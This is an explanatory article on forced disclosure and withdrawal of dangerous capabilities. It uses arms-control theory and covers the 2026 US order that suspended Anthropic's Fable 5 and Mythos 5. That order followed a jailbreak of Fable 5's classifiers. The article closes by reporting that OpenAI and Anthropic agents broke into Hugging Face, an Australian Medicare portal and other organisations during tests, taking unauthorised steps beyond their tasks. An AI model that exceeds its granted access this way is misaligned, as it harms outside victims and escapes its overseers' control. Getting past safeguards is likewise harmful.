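# Compelled disclosure or withdrawal of hazardous AI capabilities under outside pressure

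## What it means to be forced to reveal or give up a dangerous capability

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for every customer. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and kept economic sanctions in place to pressure it to comply.

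Compelled disclosure means revealing a capability, programme or incident because an outsider insists on it under threat of a penalty, as was demanded of Iraq. Compelled withdrawal means taking a capability out of use, dismantling it or deleting it under the same kind of threat. Anthropic faced a demand of this kind. The outsider (a government, a regulator, a rival state) is the demanding party, and the state or company it presses is the target.

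Demands to reveal or give up a dangerous capability are very new in AI but have a long history in arms control. The weapons cases are useful because regimes have fallen and archives have opened, so scholars can sometimes compare what a target declared with what it actually had. Most of the evidence about AI still comes from the companies under pressure and the officials pressuring them.

### Demands that look alike

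"Give it up" can mean several things, and the parties to a dispute do not always mean the same one. A demanding party may want the target:

- to reveal that a capability exists, for instance by filing a list of weapons or reporting what a model did in testing
- to give access to it, so that inspectors can walk through a plant or outside testers can run a model
- to restrict its use, barring some users or some purposes while the thing itself stays where it is
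- to destroy it
- to prove that it is gone, which is a separate job from destroying it and often a harder one

The treaty that made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone sets separate duties for disclosing a dangerous capability and for giving it up. The *Safeguards Glossary* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes around the world, summarises these duties. Each party must declare any capability to manufacture nuclear explosives. It must also dismantle and destroy any device it built before the treaty took force, and destroy the factories or convert them to peaceful work. The agency then verifies the dismantling, destruction or conversion.

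A state or company can do one of these things without doing the others. A state can let inspectors into every building on its list but leave another building off the list. It can also burn its stocks in secret and then have no evidence of it to show inspectors. The US order to Anthropic was a demand for restriction. It barred certain users from the models but did not require the company to delete the models.

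### Compellence, and why a threat needs a promise

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguished deterrence, which uses threats to keep an adversary from starting something, from what he called compellence, which uses threats to make an adversary do something. Demands to disclose or withdraw a capability are compellence.

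A state that wants to deter an adversary sets up a threat, such as a minefield, and waits, ideally forever, because the punishment comes only if the adversary acts. A state that wants to compel an adversary has to act first, and often has to keep punishing it until it complies. Economic sanctions on a country that has not yet declared its weapons are a good example of compellence.

Schelling identified two further difficulties with compellence. It needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can always put off complying, but too short a deadline makes compliance impossible. Compellent demands also tend to be vague about how much is enough. An order to "cooperate" is open-ended, unlike an order to "do nothing". An order to declare everything is especially open-ended, because only the target could know all that it has to declare, and even the target may not.

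Schelling also insisted that any coercive threat needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener believes that stopping will save him. Otherwise, he has no reason to stop. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the book's opening chapter, Schelling stated the general condition that the victim must believe the pain depends on what he does.

A deterrer proves daily that it will not shoot at someone who stays put, by not shooting. A compeller has a much harder time giving such assurance. It must persuade the target that retreating one mile will not bring a demand for a second, and Schelling could suggest little that would show this in advance beyond a long record of keeping one's word. He added that once a coercive campaign is under way, the coercer is tempted to re-examine its aims and change them halfway through.

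### The assurance dilemma

For decades scholars accepted this point but mostly studied threats. They usually reasoned that punishment also harms the punisher, so a coercer that has got what it wanted has no motive to continue, and a target can assume it will be safe if it complies. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), the political scientist Reid Pauly argued that targets often cannot assume this, and that even severe and believable threats fail when targets doubt that complying will keep them safe. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, likewise treats credible assurance as a second, neglected component of coercion.

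Pauly also argues that what a coercer does to make its threat credible tends to make its promise of restraint less credible. He calls this the assurance dilemma. Greater military power makes the threat more believable, but it also leaves less to stop the coercer from attacking after the target has disarmed. A broad sanctions coalition hurts the target more, but its members may not all agree to lift the sanctions.

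*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025), the book that grew out of this work, explains why a target might expect punishment even after complying. The coercer may be insincere and want its enemy weakened, or it may be sincere and still punish because of the structure of the dispute.

One problem is entanglement, where a single punishment is tied to several demands. A target that gives in on its weapons may still be punished for its human rights record. New issues from outside a deal can also disrupt it. In August 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in exchange for five detained Americans. Iran released them in September and the money moved to Qatar. Then Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had used any of it.

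A negotiator can also lose control over allies and domestic institutions, which Pauly calls spoilers when they want more from the target than the negotiator does. In 2017, the US Congress passed a law restricting the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia. A target reading that law would see that the threat was firmer, but also that the president might be unable to lift the sanctions.

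For disclosure, the most important reason is that a confession gives the coercer new information. A coercer may honestly intend to spare a target that confesses, then learn from the confession that the programme was larger than it had thought, and change its mind. The target can foresee this. Pauly compares it to an interrogation, in which a careful suspect admits only what the police can already prove. The coercer can reduce the problem by showing the target how much it already knows, so that a confession reveals less. The remedies for the other problems are to tie each demand to its own punishment, and to sideline or win over the spoilers.

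The poor record of US threats is at least suggestive evidence for Pauly's theory. The counts he collects put their success rate at 18, 29 or 31 per cent, depending on the method. The rate in his own tally of attempts to stop nuclear programmes is much higher, at 15 successes in 21, but he counts any nuclear concession as a success, even a temporary one, and does not offer the figure as proof of his theory. The proof has to come from four detailed case studies (South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran), in which he uses documents, recordings and interviews to work out what the targets believed at the time. This is the right kind of evidence for a claim about beliefs, though it depends heavily on the researcher's judgment.

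Iran in 2003 fits Pauly's argument poorly. By his own account, Iran scaled back its weapons work under severe military threats after the US invasion of Iraq, even though no one tried to assure it. He replies that the concession was only partial, that the programme moved to more deniable work, and that Iranian leaders then sought assurances. So a large enough threat can apparently win some concession with very little assurance.

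### When complying is worth it

A little arithmetic shows how both things can be true. The formula and numbers are made up for illustration. Pauly draws the target's choice as a decision tree without numbers.

Let P be the punishment, measured as a cost to the target. Let t be the chance that punishment follows if the target defies, and q the chance that the target is spared if it complies. Let C be what compliance itself costs: the lost weapon, the embarrassment, the customers who leave. Defiance then costs tP on average. Compliance costs C for certain, plus (1 − q)P for the risk of punishment anyway. The target complies only if

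C + (1 − q)P < tP, which rearranges to C < P(t + q − 1).

The right-hand side is the highest cost of compliance the target will accept. With t fixed at 0.8, it comes out as follows.

| Chance that compliance is spared (q) | Limit on C when P = 100 | Limit on C when P = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the target faces an 80 per cent chance of punishment whether or not it complies. The limit on what it will give up to comply is therefore zero, and doubling the punishment does not raise it. Below q = 0.2 the limit is negative, and a harsher threat makes defiance more attractive.

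Higher up the table, a more severe punishment lowers the q needed for compliance. A target that would lose 40 by complying needs q to be above 0.6 when P is 100, but only above 0.4 when P is 200. This fits Pauly's view that targets take bigger risks to escape worse punishments, while some assurance is always necessary. When t is 0.8, q must be above 0.2 however large the punishment is.

The dilemma appears when t rises and q falls at the same time. Suppose a legislature makes sanctions nearly automatic but also hard to lift, so that t rises from 0.8 to 0.95 and q falls from 0.9 to 0.6. With P at 100, the limit falls from 70 to 55, so the target is less willing to comply even though the threat is more credible.

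The model assumes that the punishment is the same on both branches, although a confession might well bring a worse one, and that the target weighs risks calmly. It also does not specify what counts as complying. A target with nothing left to declare can only say so, and if the demanding party does not believe it, the target is treated as if it had refused. In that situation, q depends on whether anyone can check the declaration.

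### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is the target's formal account of what it has, had or did. Nuclear inspectors judge whether it is correct, meaning that everything in it is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. If a state owns twelve bombs and declares only ten, giving the exact location and design of each, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

The IAEA (2013) describes verifying both the correctness and the completeness of states' declarations as its right and obligation under its standard agreements with them. Checking correctness gives confidence that nobody has diverted declared nuclear material to weapons, while checking completeness is meant to give confidence that there are no undeclared nuclear activities. For two decades the agency mostly checked correctness, by visiting declared facilities and measuring declared material, until the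 discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme in 1991 showed that this approach could miss undeclared activities.

An inspector can test a declaration's correctness by visiting the listed places and comparing them with the list, but testing its completeness means considering everywhere else. Finding one hidden warehouse is enough to show that the declaration is incomplete, but finding a hundred empty warehouses doesn't show that it is complete. An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* conceded that nobody can deal with completeness effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state. That cooperation is hard to rely on when the state is acting under threat and may fear that each further admission will bring more punishment.

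### What an AI capability is

An AI capability is harder to point to than a bomb, which is an object in one place. The capability depends on the model's weights, the very large set of numbers fixed by training and stored by a company as files. It also depends on the tools around the weights. A model that can run code, use a network and try again after a failure may be able to carry out an intrusion that the same weights could only describe in a plain chat window. Finally, the capability depends on access, meaning who can use the weights and tools, and on what terms.

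Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that keep users from a model's dangerous capabilities. Better safeguards make those capabilities harder to reach but don't remove them. Anthropic implies that the capabilities remain when it describes a universal jailbreak (a technique that gets past a model's safeguards very broadly) as "unblocking a wide range of cyber capabilities". The company also says it suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

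Access to the two models differed before the export-control order, with Fable 5 widely available and Mythos 5 mostly restricted to vetted organisations, according to the German broadcaster DW. The order then restricted access by nationality, which shut out even Anthropic's own foreign employees. When the US Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic could restore access because the suspension had left the models intact.

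Destruction would mean deleting every copy of the weights. A company may be able to do this if it has kept them to itself. If it has published them, or a thief has taken them, ordering the company to delete its copies would leave the others in existence.

An AI developer may also leave a capability out of its declaration in good faith, because nobody has yet found the prompt or tool that brings it out. A government with decent records, by contrast, can find out how many warheads it built.

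## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By about 10 p.m. on Friday 12 June it had switched both off, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. Most accounts of those three weeks come from the company, officials, or unnamed people close to either. The two sides broadly agree on the order of events, but disagree about how serious the flaw in Fable 5 was and whether Anthropic first refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model.

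### The models and the Amazon report

The two products run on the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's fullest account of the episode, rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The vetted organisations that could use Mythos 5 belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Fable 5, the public version, has heavier safeguards, chiefly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests or answers that look like help with hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a request that narrowly got through would still be unlikely to do damage. It calls this over-blocking a safety margin.

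Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructed the affair for Fortune from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", and the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic then widened access to the first Mythos model over the spring. Officials approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The additions included a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

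The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the June order, after learning that Mythos had reached a foreign entity tied to the Chinese Communist Party (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had cut off the firm and had not needed a threat of export controls to do so.

In the week of the launch, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way around its safeguards. According to Anthropic, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary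 Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so Amazon's report may have been a response to that request. Nolan (2026) thought it unclear whether Amazon had run the tests at the White House's request or on its own initiative. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from the shutdown.

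### Friday 12 June

At least five companies besides Amazon raised concerns with senior officials in calls on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that on a call at 1 pm Eastern time, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without saying what it was.

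In the letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere. He warned of criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply. He gave no reason for the restrictions, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

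The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The result was the complete withdrawal that, according to the Anthropic source, officials had demanded in the 1 pm call.

### Whether Anthropic refused

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI and crypto czar, published the government's account on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined the administration's request to fix it or take the model out of service. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks also said the administration had issued the export control "reluctantly" and would lift it once Anthropic patched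 the flaw.

Senior White House officials backed him up, telling Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking and that Bessent had told Amodei directly that he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was "no, we're not going to do anything".

A source close to Anthropic disputed part of this account, telling Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue. Anthropic's statement that evening did not mention a request. In it, the company complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence and called the affair a misunderstanding.

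Both versions say that Amodei told officials the bypass was too minor to justify pulling the model, and that the models stayed online until the letter came. He almost certainly declined to take Fable 5 down that afternoon, but it is much less clear whether he also refused to repair it. Security experts told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, that fixing this type of flaw takes weeks. With only 90 minutes to "fix it or withdraw it", Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model. Schelling's warning about deadlines too short to meet applies here, at least on the timetable that Anthropic's side describes.

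Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had sought a voluntary pause or repair before the order and, if so, when. They also asked whether it had given Anthropic the facts behind its concern and a chance to respond. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

### The legal instrument

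Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS has often used these letters to stop American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) judged the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national.

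Lutnick cited two grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown described in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for the finding of risk, but it knew of no precedent for applying that regulation to every foreign person, regardless of their country or intended use.

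The larger dispute is over whether a company exports anything by serving a model online. Under the "deemed export" rule, US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Whether this rule applies depends largely on what Anthropic releases when a customer types a question and reads the answer.

Rozenshtein (2026) thought in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the model's weights were the clearest fit, because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights alone would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers needed to repair the flaw.

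The government could argue instead that the models' answers are the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helped someone build an intrusion tool might qualify. The essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, raises the difficulty that Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help produce.

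That leaves access to the running model, but the government's own past advice weighs against counting that as an export. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export. BIS still has them on its website. In January the House also passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been less necessary if existing law already covered it.

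Commerce's best reply may be distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If access lets a foreign rival extract the technology gradually, access begins to look like a release. The Harvard Law Review essay found that the nearest analogy does not help the government, because the regulations do not count giving a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as a deemed export, even though an engineer can, with difficulty, work back from it to the source code.

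Lawyers therefore disagreed about whether the order was legal. Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, called the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order thrown out, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later.

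Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications, did not have to approve it.

### The government's case

The administration based its argument on Anthropic's own repeated warnings that the hacking skills of Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. Anthropic then released such a model to the public as Fable 5, relying on safeguards to block access to those skills. Officials reasoned that if someone could get past the safeguards, the public had the dangerous model. Sacks pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and he argued that a way of operating a cyberweapon was undeniably serious.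 In his view, the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

An official also complained to Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and distributed the model anyway. This is true in the limited sense that Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that no safeguard was perfect.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quoted a person familiar with the matter who said that the White House acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak. The claim rests on one unnamed source, and it is unclear how the White House came to suspect this. But the suspicion would help explain why officials used export law, and why they included Mythos 5, whose vetted users already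 had fewer safeguards to get around. The Washington Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

The order applied only to Anthropic. An administration official told Axios that no other model surpassed the level Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would in future have to go through the government. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

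In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) gives the best short defence of acting so quickly. She argues that the conservative course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits afterwards. Her argument has some force, because officials cannot take back an attack tool once it has reached a hostile state, but they can reverse a mistaken suspension. This one lasted about two and a half weeks.

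The government's earlier conduct is harder to reconcile with this defence. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to release Fable 5, and people close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department itself had tested and approved the model days before launch. Officials accused Anthropic of failing to honour an executive order on AI security that President Trump had signed on 2 June, but that order set up a voluntary arrangement with no mechanism for stopping a release. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also weakened the government's case by celebrating the controls as vindication in his own quarrel with the company, though Sacks insisted that the quarrel was unrelated.

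### How Anthropic argued

Anthropic argued that this jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, since weaker models available to anyone could do the same work. It never claimed that Fable 5 had no jailbreaks, but it said that withdrawing the model over this one would make nobody safer. It added that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

Anthropic gave most of its evidence in the post of 30 June. It reported that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Every model it tested, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

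All of these results are Anthropic's own. It gave no success rates and did not say how much help each model had, although a model can find a flaw much more easily when it is pointed to the right piece of code than when it has to search without a hint. The company's account also became fuller over time. On 12 June it described a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities and did not mention the exploit code. By 16 June several people familiar with Amazon's concerns had told Axios that those concerns centred on Fable's writing of "proofs of concept", the industry's term for such code (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Security teams routinely use proofs of concept to understand and repair flaws, so the omission may have been innocent, but they were the part of the report most likely to worry an official.

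Even if all the comparisons are right, they cover only what the Amazon researchers got out of the model. Officials had reason to ask what else the same bypass might let users obtain. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow, and that neither its own teams nor outside testers had found a universal one for Fable 5. Their failure to find one is some evidence that none exists, but it isn't proof.

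The outside checks mostly favour Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had obtained ordinary defensive work that the model was meant to do. She is a recognised expert, but it was Anthropic that showed her the report. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, said that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organised against the order, but their signatures are evidence about the policy's likely effects on defenders more than about the flaw.

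Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that the government should expect similar things of OpenAI's and Google's models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relayed Politico's report that officials were unmoved by Amodei because they felt they had "proof". They meant Amazon's findings, the same document that Moussouris had read. The two sides disagreed less about the document's contents than about how much a bypass matters when the material behind it is available elsewhere.

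### The talks and the two later letters

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, as Herrera and Nolan understood it.

Part of the trouble was that officials gave different accounts of what would satisfy them. According to press accounts, they insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can build. A US official told the Financial Times that patching the one jailbreak could be enough. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, without perfect resistance, the outcome might depend on a change of attitude, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

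The negotiations picked up once different people led them. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials while Amodei took a hands-off role, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Officials also told the company they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns, the kind of assurance that coercers often struggle to make believable.

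On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5, which had more safeguards and was the version the public was waiting for, stayed offline. The government was evidently more comfortable relying on a list of approved users than on classifiers.

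Lutnick also wrote in the letter, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. He kept the right to change the scope of the licence requirement if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

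Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited a new BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", meaning the chance that the models would reach unintended users.

### What the settlement changed

The main technical change Anthropic announced was a new classifier, which it trained while working with the government to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, a figure that does not cover variations on the technique or jailbreaks in general. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often, but said it would pass blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8 and try to reduce the false alarms.

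Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the same safeguards whose failure had led the department to act on 12 June. When a House member pressed Kessler in July on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the department handles assessment, and named CAISI. CAISI's findings would therefore be the obvious place to look for the government's technical case, but the view quoted here is known only from Anthropic's account.

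The table compares the complaints officials had made, on and off the record, with the situation on 30 June. The right-hand column is based on Anthropic's post and Lutnick's announcement.

| Complaint | Position on 30 June |
|---|---|
| The technique in Amazon's report gets past the safeguards | A new classifier blocks it in over 99 per cent of cases, by Anthropic's count |
| Someone may find other jailbreaks | Still true; Anthropic will investigate significant ones quickly, notify the government and share new safeguards for testing |
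| Foreign nationals can use the models | They can again, with no licence |
| Mythos may reach partners linked to China | Anthropic is coordinating with the government as it widens access to Glasswing partners |
| Anthropic did not take the government's concerns seriously | Anthropic promises earlier access to future models, plus staff and computing power for government testing and joint research |

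Anthropic gave a technical answer only to the complaint about Amazon's technique. It responded to most of the others with promises about future conduct, in particular that it would let government testers examine its most capable models and their safeguards before a broad release. DW, citing a Reuters account of Lutnick's letter, reported that one condition for lifting the controls was a commitment to detect and address security risks proactively. It is unclear which changes or assurances persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

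Anthropic also proposed a way to avoid a repeat. Nobody in the industry has an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is, so a developer and a government can look at the same finding and reach opposite conclusions, as these two did. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, the company began drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do
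- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone can obtain the technique

The first criterion on the list turns Anthropic's June argument into a standard. A jailbreak that unlocks only what weaker models offer would score low on it, even if it beat the safeguard every time. Officials may have accepted some of this reasoning, since Politico had reported on 18 June that the company and the government were working on a joint framework for judging jailbreaks. However, the draft that Anthropic described on 30 June named only companies as its partners.

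Each side described the outcome without admitting a mistake. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to ensure "alignment" across the government. This made the restoration sound like the end of a review, although no law required Anthropic to seek approval for a release. Anthropic described productive conversations and a constructive resolution, but still maintained that the technique had unlocked only routine work. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, interpreted the outcome as a return to the position before the order, with closer cooperation. Bove also noted that the risk of another shutdown could remain a concern for the public share sale Anthropic was preparing.

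Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with officials about their models. Anthropic says it had notified the government, submitted to testing and received approval, but it still lost its product for more than two weeks.

### GPT-5.6 and the models that followed

The new approach also affected OpenAI's next release. On Wednesday 24 June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go at first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for this, two people familiar with the matter told The Information. The request came from two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American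 company to restrict a model before launch.

The GPT-5.6 preview began on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick partly released Mythos 5. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organisations were approved. The administration decided case by case which customers could take part, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), though its criteria were unclear.

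OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, as Fortune (2026) noted, but also said a staggered release was not its preferred way to launch models. CAISI then tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, and the administration dropped the limits by 8 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

It is debatable whether this counts as compulsion. The reporting describes a request, with no letter and no stated penalty. But two weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen the government force Anthropic's best models offline within hours, and one person familiar with that order had told Axios that its ultimate effect would be that "companies will not screw with the White House". OpenAI therefore had reason to expect a penalty if it refused.

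Kessler came close to confirming this in July. The executive order of 2 June asks developers to voluntarily offer the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

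## Demands that OpenAI and Anthropic account for break-ins by their agents, 2026

The June order dealt with what outsiders might do with Anthropic's models. By the end of July, governments also had to deal with models that had broken into other organisations' computers by themselves while their developers were training or testing them. The models were running as agents, carrying out long series of actions with little supervision. Governments wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to say what their agents had done, how often and to whom. Only the companies had the logs needed to answer, and OpenAI, at least, had not finished reading its own.

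### The incidents and when people learned of them

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. OpenAI had publicly admitted its agents' role by 22 July, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

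On 18 June, a few weeks before that attack, an OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics in a portal connected to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI had set it to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions, and when it had trouble finding the figures, it took unauthorised steps, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. OpenAI says the model accessed no personal health records.

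OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in August, when the Hugging Face attack led it to review past training incidents. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. About a week earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

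Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI and Medicare | Anthropic and three organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | 18 June | From April |
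| When the company knew | 20 July | August | By 30 July |
| When the victim or government knew | By 16 July, before OpenAI did | 10 September | Unclear |
| When the public learned | 16 July (the attack); by 22 July (OpenAI's part in it) | Late September | 30 July |
| What prompted disclosure | Hugging Face had already announced the attack | OpenAI's review of past incidents; the prime minister then made the case public | Unclear, but it came about a week after OpenAI's admission |

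OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack within about two days of discovering it, but took at least ten days, and possibly as many as forty, to tell Australia about the Medicare incident.

### The AI Office's questions

On 2 August, the EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, gained powers to enforce the AI Act against them. Until then it had relied on informal talks, which the Commission called a "first tool of choice".

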